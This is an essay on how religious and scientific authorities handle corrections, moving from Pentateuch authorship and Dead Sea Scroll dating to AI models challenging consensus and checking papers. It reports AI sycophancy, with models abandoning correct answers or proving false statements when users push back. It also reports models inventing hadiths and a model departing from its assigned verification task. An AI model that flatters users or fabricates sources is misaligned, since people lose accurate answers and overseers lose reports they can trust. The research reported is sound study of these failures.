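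Other mistakes by a court still count as mistakes. Leviticus prescribes a sacrifice for a community that sins without knowing it, and the Mishnah applies this to people who followed a wrong ruling by the high court. A scholar who knew the ruling was wrong and followed it anyway can't use the ruling as an excuse. So even within Jewish law, the subject of a ruling determines whether a correction matters.

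### Who interprets, and what they leave to others

In the Catholic Church, the pope and the bishops in communion with him have the final say on what scripture means. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops, said in 1965 that this teaching office, the magisterium, serves the word of God and is not above it. Popes can teach infallibly only on faith and morals, and they rarely do. They mostly leave the dating of manuscripts to scholars.

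The Catholic Church's treatment of its Latin Bible, the Vulgate, shows how a text's authority can be separated from its accuracy. In 1546 the Council of Trent declared the Vulgate "authentic", and for centuries many Catholics took this to mean that it was the most accurate text. Pope Pius XII explained in 1943 that "authentic" was mainly a legal term. It meant that Catholics could safely teach from the Vulgate, but it did not settle whether a given verse matched the original Hebrew or Greek.

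Sunni Muslims, the large majority of Muslims, have no equivalent of a pope. A mufti is a scholar qualified to answer questions about Islamic law, and his answer, called a fatwa, is usually not binding. Some governments appoint an official mufti or council, but a mufti's influence still depends largely on his reputation for learning, which makes him more like one of Hardwig's experts than a judge.

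Ramadan, the month of fasting, begins with the new crescent moon. Astronomers can calculate the moon's position very precisely, but their expertise doesn't settle whether Islamic law lets a calculation replace an eyewitness. Turkey's religious authorities rely on calculation, while Saudi Arabia's still take reports from people who say they have seen the crescent.

In the largest branch of Shia Islam, a believer who is not trained in the law has to follow a senior jurist, known as a marja. A standard manual by Muhammad Kazim Yazdi, an Iraq-based jurist who died in 1919, sets a limit on this duty. The jurist has institutional authority over whether Muslims may drink wine, but no special authority over whether a particular liquid is wine. If a believer doesn't know whether a liquid is wine or vinegar and the jurist tells him it is wine, he does not have to accept this as a ruling. He can believe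 the jurist, but only as he would believe any other honest witness.

Orthodox Jews have had no high court since ancient times. They take hard questions to a rabbi known for his legal rulings, which bind the people who accept him. Here too, the law often leaves factual questions to someone else. Under the Mishnah, medical experts decide whether a sick person needs to eat on the Day of Atonement, when healthy adults must fast. The rabbi supplies the principle that saving a life overrides the fast.

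Jewish law has a rule for corrections based on newly found texts. Moses Isserles, a leading authority in sixteenth-century Kraków, wrote that when an earlier opinion turns up that later scholars had not seen, a judge need not follow those scholars, because they might have changed their minds if they had read it. Avraham Karelitz, an influential rabbi who died in 1953, was much more suspicious of rediscovered manuscripts and preferred the texts that generations of scholars had studied. This disagreement has mattered only occasionally because such finds are rare. An AI that could read every surviving manuscript and match each one to the rulings it affects would make them common.

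### Moses and the Pontifical Biblical Commission

Jews and Christians traditionally held that Moses wrote the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Bible. By 1900 most critical scholars thought that editors had compiled it from several documents, most of them written centuries after Moses. In 1902 Pope Leo XIII created the Pontifical Biblical Commission, a committee of cardinals advised by scholars, to deal with such questions.

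On 27 June 1906 the commission published its reply about Moses in the form of four questions and answers, which Creation Theology Fellowship's *Documents of the Pontifical Biblical Commission Translated* (2022) reproduces in English:

1. Were the critics' arguments strong enough to justify saying that Moses did not write these books, and that they came from sources mostly later than him? No.
2. Did Moses have to write or dictate every word? No. He could have planned the work, given the writing to others and approved the result.
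3. Could he have used earlier documents and oral traditions? Yes.
4. Could later people have added passages, explained or modernised words, and made copying errors? Yes, subject to the judgment of the Church.

The commission's reply is more flexible than its reputation suggests. Its first answer concerns the strength of the arguments available in 1906, so the commission could have changed it without contradicting itself when better arguments appeared. The other three answers allow for much of the evidence that had persuaded the critics, such as the account of Moses's death.

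Pope Pius X removed most of that flexibility in November 1907. He declared that all Catholics were bound in conscience to submit to the commission's decisions, past and future, and that anyone who attacked them in speech or writing was gravely at fault. The commission then issued more replies defending the traditional authorship of Isaiah, many of the Psalms and the Gospels. America Magazine describes how some Catholics used or misused the decisions to silence scholars they suspected of Modernism, a movement to reconcile Catholic teaching with modern thought.

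Friedrich Wilhelm Maier, a young New Testament scholar in Strasbourg, was one of the people this harmed. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, told his story in a lecture for the commission's centenary, which the Holy See published as *Relationship between Magisterium and exegetes* (2003). Maier had defended the theory that the Gospels of Matthew and Luke both draw on two earlier sources, one of them the Gospel of Mark. In 1912 a Vatican department had his commentary withdrawn from sale, and his academic career stopped. He turned down the chance to continue in another branch of theology and worked as an army chaplain, then a prison chaplain, until 1924, when a bishop cleared him to take a chair in Breslau. Ratzinger noted that almost everyone now accepts the theory.

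Pius XII changed the rules for scholarship with *Divino afflante Spiritu*, his 1943 encyclical (a formal papal letter on matters of teaching). He told Catholic scholars to work from the original languages and to use history and archaeology to find out what kind of writing each ancient author had intended. He added that the Church had fixed the meaning of only a few passages, which left scholars free to discuss the rest. John Paul II, in a speech reposted as *Address of John Paul II*, said the encyclical gave Catholic scholars "new encouragement and new directives."

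The encyclical neither mentioned nor withdrew the 1906 reply. The commission returned to the subject in a January 1948 reply to the archbishop of Paris, reproduced in Scriptural Catholicism's *Letter to Cardinal Suhard* (2017). The commission promised scholars complete liberty "within the limits of the traditional teaching of the Church." It now accepted that the Pentateuch drew on sources and that its laws had developed over time, and said that its earlier replies did not prevent further scientific study. In 1971 Pope Paul VI turned the commission into an advisory body of scholars whose decisions no longer bind anyone.

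Ratzinger was president of the commission and head of the Vatican's doctrinal office when he gave the lecture, yet he conceded that the commission's early decisions "overly enlarged the area of certainties that the faith can guarantee", left scholars too little room and damaged the Church's credibility. For at least 37 years, a Catholic who deferred to the commission on who wrote the Pentateuch would have been following a less reliable source than the scholars it overruled.

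### Dating the Dead Sea Scrolls

The Dead Sea Scrolls are about 1,000 ancient Jewish manuscripts from caves in the Judaean desert, and they include the oldest known copies of most books of the Hebrew Bible. Hardly any carry a date, so scholars have mostly dated them by palaeography, the study of old handwriting, using a timeline of scripts with very few securely dated examples between the fourth century BCE and the second century CE.

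Popović, Dhali and colleagues (2025), in *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis*, set out to correct that timeline with a model called Enoch:

1. They took samples from 30 manuscripts for radiocarbon dating, which estimates when the animal that supplied the parchment died. Before testing, they removed fatty material that could distort the result. They got 27 valid dates and used 24 of the manuscripts to train Enoch.
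2. A neural network separated the ink from the background in photographs of the scrolls, leaving black letters on white.
3. Other software measured how the pen strokes curve and which letter shapes recur, and the team compressed the measurements into 20 numbers for each image.
4. A fairly simple statistical model learned to predict the radiocarbon date from those numbers. The team avoided larger models trained on other material, partly because experts on the scrolls might reasonably object to a model that had learned from unrelated handwriting.

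To test Enoch, the team left each sample out of the training data in turn and had Enoch predict its date. The predictions missed the radiocarbon dates by 28 to 31 years on average, depending on how the team treated small secondary peaks in the radiocarbon results. Then they ran Enoch on 135 scrolls with no radiocarbon date. Palaeographers judged 107 of the estimates (79%) realistic, 13 too old and 11 too young, and could not decide about the other four.

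The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because the palaeographers who judged the estimates were members of the team. They also relied on the kind of expertise that Enoch is meant to correct, so they could have rejected correct estimates and accepted wrong ones. Popović and colleagues calculate that a random guess would have had only a 5% chance of success, but they count a guess as successful only if it falls in the right 25-year period. If the experts would accept any date within 75 years of their own, a random guess in the 500-year range would pass about 30% of the time. Enoch still did much better than that, but the radiocarbon test is stronger evidence.

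Both the radiocarbon dates and Enoch's estimates are generally older than the traditional dates. They suggest that the Herodian style of writing, which palaeographers had dated from the mid-first century BCE onward, was already in use in the second century BCE, alongside the style it supposedly replaced. Some results are harder to explain. Enoch's date for a scroll of psalms falls after 100 CE, although many historians think that people hid the scrolls in the caves before the summer of 68 CE.

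The result with the most religious interest came from radiocarbon alone. It dated a fragment containing chapters 8 to 11 of the Book of Daniel to between 230 and 160 BCE. Traditional believers hold that Daniel foretold events of the 160s BCE about four centuries in advance, while most scholars think these chapters date from the time of the events. The range includes both 200 BCE, which would be a serious problem for the scholars' view, and 162 BCE, which would fit it very well. A slightly more precise date could have helped the traditional side, so science does not always count against tradition.

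Travis Williams, a scholar of religion at Tusculum University, called the first results "nothing short of groundbreaking", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Dead Sea Scrolls Changed Our Understanding of the Bible*. No religious body seems to have responded officially.

### Counting words in the Hebrew Bible

Another study published in June 2025, *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis*, comes closer to the question that troubled the commission in 1906. Faigenbaum-Golovin, Kipnis and colleagues (2025) tested whether statistics could distinguish the groups of writers that scholars believe produced much of the Hebrew Bible. They started with 50 chapters from its first nine books. Biblical scholars had already assigned these chapters to three schools: one that wrote the oldest parts of Deuteronomy, one that wrote the history from Joshua to Kings, and a group of priests.

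The method compares how often each word appears in two texts. If the same school wrote both texts and the method compares 1,000 words, about 10 should differ by an amount that chance produces one time in 100. If 40 words differ that much, the texts probably come from different writers. The method works even when the writers differ in how often they use only a few words. In The Times of Israel's *'There are no authors of the Bible in the modern sense'*, Shira Faigenbaum-Golovin, a mathematician at Duke University, says the team adapted the method from an algorithm for English texts.

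The statistics separated the three schools well and, as scholars had expected, put the first two much closer to each other than to the priests. The team then analyzed passages whose authorship is disputed, including the story of the Ark of the Covenant, the sacred chest that the Philistines capture in First Samuel and King David brings to Jerusalem in Second Samuel. Most scholars think the same authors wrote both parts. BGR's *Who Wrote The Bible?* reports that the analysis supported the minority who disagree, because the Second Samuel part matches the writers of the history, while the First Samuel part matches none of the three schools.

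A specialist can examine this modest correction by looking at which words differ. The two parts cover different episodes, so some of the difference in vocabulary may come from the subject. BGR also reports that the Book of Esther and some stories about Abraham match none of the three schools, and takes this to suggest that they are later additions. But they could also be older than all three schools.

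The study can't prove to a doubter that the schools existed. The team relied on existing scholarship to choose the key texts for each school, as the Collège de France's *Using artificial intelligence to reconstruct the origin of the Bible* explains. The statistics confirm that the three sets of chapters differ in their wording, but not why they differ. In 2011 the computer scientist Moshe Koppel and colleagues in Israel wrote software that split the Pentateuch into two strands, much as scholars do. They noted that readers who believe in a single author could see the strands as different styles. An Orthodox Jew can accept all the numbers in both studies and still believe that God dictated the Pentateuch to Moses.

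As with Enoch, there appears to be no official religious response. The Catholic Church has little reason to respond, because it no longer asks its scholars to defend Moses as the author. Thomas Römer, who co-wrote the 2025 study, can publish such work without Rome's approval, which Maier could not do in 1912.

### What religious authorities have said about AI

The Vatican has published the most. In January 2025, its departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note approved by Pope Francis (Holy See Press Office, 2025). The note calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity" and points out that it is fallible. It warns about fabricated information that resembles the truth, and says that people who look to AI for meaning risk making a substitute for God, which it calls idolatry. Quoting Francis, it says that the wisdom needed to face the deepest questions "cannot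 be sought from machines."

None of this rules out using AI to date a scroll. The note welcomes AI that helps people understand complex ideas or directs them to sound sources, but it objects to people seeking from a machine what they should seek from God. It does not explain what a bishop should do if an AI finds a mistake in a text the Church relies on.

Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical to AI, and an encyclical carries more weight than a note from two departments. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the encyclical's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence."

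Islamic fatwa bodies have mainly discussed whether AI can issue fatwas. Egypt's official fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, hosted an international conference in August 2025 on training muftis in the age of AI, and its general position is that AI may assist a mufti but can't replace him. No major fatwa council seems to have ruled on how to treat an AI's claim that a religious text is inauthentic.

*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) describes the errors that language models made in a project to catalogue Arabic books in a library in Palermo. The models misidentified important figures in early Islam, and invented library categories and hadiths. A hadith is a report of something the prophet Muhammad said or did, and it comes with a chain of names showing who heard it from whom. Specialists judge a hadith partly by asking whether each person in the chain was honest and could have met the next.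 El Ganadi argues that in fields where a claim's origin matters as much as its content, a system that can't account for its own answers can't be an epistemic authority.

That is a good reason not to accept a hadith on an AI's word, but a weaker reason to ignore an AI's arguments against one, because a specialist can check them in the same books she would use to check a colleague's.

Orthodox Judaism has no central body to speak for it, and its rabbis differ widely on AI. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State reportedly banned its use, mainly out of concern about what it would expose people to. Rabbi Abraham's website, by contrast, now offers an AI assistant based on his writings and lectures.

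Many believers have stopped waiting for official guidance. Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* describes QuranGPT, which a 20-year-old student in Kolkata launched in 2023 and which hundreds of thousands of people have used. The student saw some of their questions. One man asked how to respond to his wife's infidelity, and another person asked, "Can I beat my wife?" QuranGPT urged discussion and nonviolence, but a similar chatbot based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, has condoned killing in defence of one's duty. Ilia Delio, a theologian at Villanova University, calls such programs "shortcuts to God". They answer questions of obligation directly, with no mufti or rabbi to take responsibility for the answer.

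### When a fact bears on a duty

Critics of religious authority argue that an office will protect its own claims and call this guarding the faith. The early papal response to Valla, the ruling on the Johannine Comma and the trial of Galileo are all evidence for this view. The 1907 order is perhaps the clearest example, because it made it a sin to publish a better answer to a historical question. An office also usually decides the limits of its own authority. In the story of the oven, the majority decided that the majority view should prevail, and the verse Rabbi Jeremiah cited in support, Exodus 23:2, in its plain sense warns against following a majority into wrongdoing.

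Defenders reply that facts alone can't settle what people are obliged to do. Even if every one of Enoch's dates is right, it doesn't follow that anyone may work on the Sabbath. That conclusion also needs a premise about what people ought to do, which for believers comes from God through the people he has authorised to interpret his word.

The reply is correct, but it shields fewer rulings from outside correction than its defenders want, because religious rulings often rest on facts. Suppose a council of muftis forbids a kind of loan because of a certain hadith. An AI points out that one man in the hadith's chain of transmission was born ten years after the death of the teacher he claims to have heard it from. A specialist can check both dates in the biographical dictionaries that Muslim scholars have kept for over a thousand years. If the AI is right, the chain is broken by the council's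 own standards. The council may still have good grounds for the ban, such as a sounder hadith or long agreement among jurists, and it is for the council to decide whether those are enough. But if the muftis keep citing the broken chain as sound, they are wrong about a fact, and their office gives them no special authority on that question.

The reply also fails where the doctrine is itself a claim about what happened. Ratzinger rejected the idea that believers can know nothing about history through faith and must leave all of it to historians. He listed the virgin birth, the Last Supper and the bodily resurrection of Jesus as events that the Church "can and must defend" against historians who think they know better. A Catholic can't treat those as questions of obligation alone. AI is unlikely to find decisive evidence about any of these events, because few sources survive and scholars have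 studied them for centuries. Conflict is much more likely over the smaller factual claims that an office has attached to its doctrines, as the commission did with Moses.

Believers therefore have good reason to let their authorities decide what their religion requires, but little reason to defer to them about dates, authors or chains of transmission. An authority that accepted this could state which facts each ruling depends on, so that correcting one of those facts would prompt a review of the ruling instead of a quarrel about disobedience. It could also leave factual questions to scholars and not punish them for their answers, as the Catholic Church has mostly done since 1971.

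Keeping a record of the opinions that lost would also help. The Mishnah does this, and explains that a later court may want to rely on one of them. The rabbis outvoted Eliezer about the oven and expelled him, but the Mishnah still records his opinion next to the majority's.

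## Can AI find errors that the consensus denies?

If a language model were trained on a whole library, its training data would include losing opinions like Rabbi Eliezer's, but the winning ones would appear far more often. If the model repeats the view found in most texts, it will defend errors that a community has not yet noticed.

If a model could only repeat the consensus, the case for deferring to it would be much weaker. A doctor who deferred to it would be deferring to the average textbook, and if authors then used the model to write the next textbooks, its mistakes would become harder to correct. A court or church that consulted it would get back its own settled view and might mistake this for independent support. People who insist on checking corrections would lose less, because they would simply find few worth checking.

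### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model in 1633 whose training text includes everything people had written by then. If someone asked it about Galileo's claim that the earth moves, they argue, it would call the claim delusional. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most of what people had written about astronomy by 1633 put a motionless earth at the centre.
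2. How often a claim appears in the training text determines whether a model treats it as true.
3. A model has no other way to reach the truth, because it can't run experiments or reason about causes.

They add that the model would more readily have accepted Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers. A post on the Vatican Observatory website quotes the argument sympathetically and jokes that the Inquisition tried Galileo because its AIs recommended it.

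Felin and Holweg also discuss powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds can. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers succeeded, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. Anyone who followed the evidence and the experts would have given up. Felin and Holweg conclude that new knowledge often starts with people who believe more than the evidence supports and so run experiments that produce new evidence.

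They admit that they picked an example in which the believers turned out to be right. Fleischmann and Pons, who claimed to have achieved cold fusion, also believed more than the evidence supported. An experimenter doesn't need to be confident in an idea to test it. Someone who gives an idea one chance in fifty can still think it worth a summer's work, so a model that rated flight unlikely could still have recommended building gliders.

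*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* treats the Galileo example as an objection to Bayesian reasoning, which requires beliefs to match the strength of the evidence. On that reading, the objection applies to people as much as to machines, since the evidence available in 1616 also gave careful astronomers reason to doubt heliocentrism.

### Does frequency decide what a model concludes?

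In 1633, books that put the earth at the centre outnumbered those that didn't, but the model's training data would also have included Kepler's tables, Gassendi's report on Mercury and decades of argument on both sides.

Because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, what it writes depends heavily on what it is asked. Suppose that 95 of 100 astronomy books put the earth at the centre and 5 put the sun there. Asked to complete "The centre of the world is", the model would probably write "the earth". But if someone gave it two tables of predicted planetary positions, one of them Kepler's, and asked which better matched a list of observations, the useful passages in its training text would be those that compare predictions with observations, whatever their writers thought about the sun. A good enough model could choose Kepler's table even though few books agreed with him.

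Developers also train current models on problems with known answers and reward the right answer, however rarely it appears in print. A model can work out the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, so it can't be relying only on how often an answer appears in its training data.

Frequency matters more when a model answers from memory. The models in Gracia's study often gave the uncorrected version of an EU law, but the larger ones almost always chose the corrected version when they saw both with dates and labels. Research on retracted papers supports this. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. None of its 6,510 reports, 30 for each paper, mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and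 asked ten times whether each was true. The model answered yes or leaned towards yes about two-thirds of the time.

That model was small and is now old. Its failure also differs from the one Felin and Holweg predict. A retracted paper usually looks as convincing as it did before, and the model may never have been given the retraction notice. Telling the model about the retraction would help more than making it more willing to disagree.

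### Training a model on old books

A few researchers have tried something close to the 1633 experiment. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a very small model on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, after filtering out modern astronomy. He then trained it further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors who put the earth at the centre. Another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 1,680 of the model's responses before this second stage and 1,680 after it:

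| | Before the old astronomy | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mentions the earth moving** | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| **Clearly states that it moves** | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| **Clearly favours a motionless or central earth** | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| **No clear position** | 41% | 54% |

If a model's conclusions depended only on how often claims appeared in its training text, training on Ptolemy should have made it more likely to assert that the earth is motionless. Instead, its answers became vaguer. But this is weak evidence, because about 94% of the output was only partly coherent. One response includes the statement that "the whole earth moves on its axis" in a confused passage about Saturn and the zodiac. Some of the general books were also fairly recent, so a few modern ideas may have got past the filter.

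De Bernardis also trained a larger modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old astronomy. It then wrote about celestial spheres and epicycles much more often. It also favoured a central earth more often, mainly because it used this older style more often. Within each style, its position changed relatively little. Because the model had already learned modern astronomy, it can't show what a model limited to the knowledge of 1633 would have written.

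*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that later knowledge still affects a modern model's answers when the model is told to forget it, especially if the link between that knowledge and the question is indirect. Researchers therefore train models only on old text. One of the largest, talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before about 1930. Its developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old documents.

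*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of whether knowledge from after the cutoff date leaked into TypewriterLM and similar language models. The researchers asked the models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff date suggests a leak.

So far these models have produced more curiosities than discoveries. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained one on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

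Talkie's developers want to find out whether such models can make discoveries that came after their training cutoff. *Introducing talkie* lists candidates including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. It also cites a harder test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

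This is a good test because the training text would contain a way to check the answer. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, and general relativity gives that figure without any adjustment. But the people running the test know the answer, so they would have to avoid hinting at it in their questions. No model seems to have passed yet, though a failure would prove little. Talkie's training text is about a fiftieth of the 13 trillion tokens that Felin and Holweg estimate for leading models in early 2024, so the model might just be too weak.

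Some corrections need no new measurement, because the error already conflicts with things people accept. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that the dates of a model's training data set a formal limit on what it can produce, regardless of scale. That is right about measurements. Nobody could have learned from the books of 1846 how many women would die in Semmelweis's clinic after doctors began washing their hands.

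### Two hypotheses in computer science

The clearest case comes from the study of how fast computers can solve problems, and it involves two of them. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −8, 1, 3, 5, the answer is yes, because −8 + 3 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two places on a map. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n places.

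In decades of trying, researchers found small savings but never lowered the exponents 2 and 3, and many came to assume that nobody could. These assumptions are called the 3SUM hypothesis, for the exponent 2, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, for the exponent 3.

Neither hypothesis had been proved, but the evidence for both seemed good. Researchers had found many reductions, which are ways of turning one problem into another so that a fast method for the second also solves the first. These reductions linked the two problems to many others, including problems about geometry, networks and the comparison of tree-shaped data. A fast enough method for some of these would have disproved one of the hypotheses, but nobody had found such a method.

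Like the case against flight in 1903, the evidence was a long record of failure by capable people. If Felin and Holweg are right, a model trained on this literature should have repeated that the problems were hard.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The running-time exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

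The improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n². The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new figure was half the old one, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The new algorithm also has enormous fixed overhead that these figures don't include, so nobody will use it in its present form. The improvement matters because, under the hypotheses, no reduction in the exponents was possible, however small.

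An Anthropic employee had been using an internal model to study open problems in cryptography, including one about codes that are secure only if a problem related to 3SUM is hard. The employee asked Claude to verify and improve those codes, but it instead found a faster way to solve the 3SUM-related problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens with no human input. In June, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) had reported that AI had not yet mastered choosing which questions to ask. In this case a person chose the topic, but nobody told Claude to attack the assumption that the problem was hard.

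The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers when only some entries in the answer are needed. Fast multiplication methods save work by calculating intermediate results that many entries share, but they produce every entry. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and skips the intermediate results used only for unneeded entries. Reductions then extend the saving to many other problems, including 3SUM and shortest paths. Experts had designed most of those reductions to show that the problems were hard.

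Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote the proof so that people outside their specialty could follow it. They replaced a reduction that Claude had invented with established ones, supplied missing citations and removed the algorithm's reliance on random choices. They also extended it to refute three related conjectures. They left out some slightly faster versions of the algorithm because these were much more complicated. An Anthropic model then checked the main results in Lean.

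Researchers have lost their reason for thinking some problems are hard, even though no one has found a faster way to solve them. For example, the best known method for finding three points on a straight line among n points still takes about n² steps, but researchers can no longer cite the 3SUM hypothesis as evidence that it can't be improved.

### How the field responded

Computer scientists reacted with excitement, anger and a good deal of fear. Some were upset that Anthropic had approached only two researchers, under a confidentiality agreement. Many asked who deserves credit for a proof that a machine assembled from a whole field's ideas.

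Vassilevska Williams had long believed that the three related conjectures were false, and by 2023 she and her student Shyan Akmal had tried essentially the approach that Claude later used, but without Coppersmith's method. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper proposing the conjectures to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Both refuted the conjectures within half an hour. After one more prompt, both found an algorithm that, combined with known reductions, refutes the 3SUM and shortest paths hypotheses. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts.

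She ran the successful version only once on each model, but the results suggest that these two models needed a dissenting expert's idea to get past the consensus. The internal model got past it without such a hint, though it too built on decades of published work. When she asked the public models to spell out the consequences, they did so correctly but doubted the result because it seemed too surprising. So the consensus influenced them, as it would influence a careful mathematician, but did not stop them from finding the argument.

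On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted an even better-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, and published the proof with a Lean version. The hypothesis concerns puzzles that require setting a row of switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, and the hypothesis was that the work needed to solve the puzzles must also grow exponentially, whatever the method. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* that disproving the hypothesis would not give a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

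*OpenAI Used AI to Refute a Hypothesis Underpinning Computer Science* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask for confidentiality. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before releasing everything.

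The two men helped to publish a challenge to their own hypothesis, whereas Johann Klein blocked an inquiry into Semmelweis's results. The correction was easier for computer scientists to accept, because a computer could check the refutations and they had always known that the hypotheses were unproved.

### When nothing settles the question

In history, medicine and law, a model that disagrees with the experts often can't prove its case. It may also be disagreeing because the user wants it to. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models of the time mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. The new answer was usually right, but in about 15% of all cases it was wrong.

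In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested something closer to a false correction by altering competition problems to make their statements false and asking models to prove them. GPT-5, the best performer, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Lean would reject such a proof, but no program can reject a plausible essay arguing that a medieval charter is forged. A historian can at least ask about the charter in two separate conversations, saying in one that she thinks it is genuine and in the other that she thinks it is forged. If the AI raises the same objection both times, it probably isn't just agreeing with her, though the objection could still be wrong.

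Medical benchmarks can't show that AI can overturn a medical consensus. Microsoft's system beat individual doctors at reaching diagnoses that other doctors had already established. If the whole profession misunderstood a disease, the benchmark's answer key would probably contain the same mistake. An AI could still find that published trials contradict the case for a standard treatment, and researchers could then test the treatment on patients.

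In history, Enoch's redating of the Dead Sea Scrolls comes closest to being an exception, but the authority for that challenge came from radiocarbon dating. In law, an AI can show that an expert's statistics had no basis, but not in the same way that a settled reading of a statute is wrong, because its meaning in practice depends partly on what courts have decided.

The consensus beliefs that AI has clearly overturned are therefore ones that an argument or calculation can refute. They include Erdős's conjecture about distances, the hypotheses in computer science, and some specialists' answers to physics problems. People can sometimes confirm such results quickly. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when Claude resolved an algebra problem from 1939, others had verified the answer by the next morning.

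A model as capable as today's models, but trained only on books available in 1633, could probably have worked out from Galileo's observations of Venus that Ptolemy's system was false, however many books supported it. It could not have shown that the earth moves, because doing so required measurements nobody had yet made.

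## How often are AI's corrections right, and who can check them all?

When an AI refutes a famous conjecture, experts check the argument right away. Most errors in published research are much smaller, and reports of them don't get the same attention. An AI can now read thousands of papers cheaply and report several possible errors in each. Whether these reports help depends on how many are right and who has time to check them.

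### A checker run on 2,500 papers

The most detailed measurement comes from machine learning. In December 2025 Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues published *To Err Is Human*, for which they ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 2,500 papers. They drew the papers at random from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from a journal, TMLR. All of the papers had passed peer review. The checker works in four steps:

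1. One copy of GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. Its instructions tell it to ignore novelty and writing quality.
2. A second copy re-examines each item and removes the ones it considers false alarms. It marks a mistake as potentially serious if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader.
3. A smaller model sorts the mistakes by type.
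4. GPT-5 suggests a correction if there is a safe one.

The checker flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics, and about 27% of the papers had a flag marked as serious. In one example, a paper described a dataset of 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so it must have learned the right figure in training.

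To measure precision, the team randomly picked 60 papers with a serious flag and split them up to check. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 87%. The bigger concerns are that the people judging the flags had built the checker, and that they sampled only papers with a serious flag, so the result may not hold for the 73% of papers without one.

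The checker's "serious" label was only a rough guide. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as serious and the human reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked serious by both. Someone who read only the checker's serious flags would have missed 24 of the 86 mistakes the reviewers considered serious.

To measure recall, the team took five papers by its own members, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. The checker found an average of 60% of them over three runs. It found two-thirds of the mathematical mistakes but only a little over half of those in the prose. Recall on real mistakes in published papers may well be lower because, unlike the planted ones, they have already got past the authors and referees.

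Taken at face value, these figures imply that the checker misses about 2.6 mistakes in an average paper. If 83.2% of its 4.66 flags are real, it finds about 3.9 mistakes, and if those are 60% of the total, the paper contains about 6.5.

### Harder tests

GPT-5 did much worse in a test published a month earlier. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used AI models to plant 713 errors in recent machine-learning papers, one at a time. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the team filtered out changes that were too easy to spot. They asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 came first, but its top three passages included the planted error only 19.2% of the time, and its top ten 39.1%. A referee who checked ten passages in each of 100 papers would therefore read 1,000 passages to find about 39 planted errors, though some of the other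 passages might contain real mistakes.

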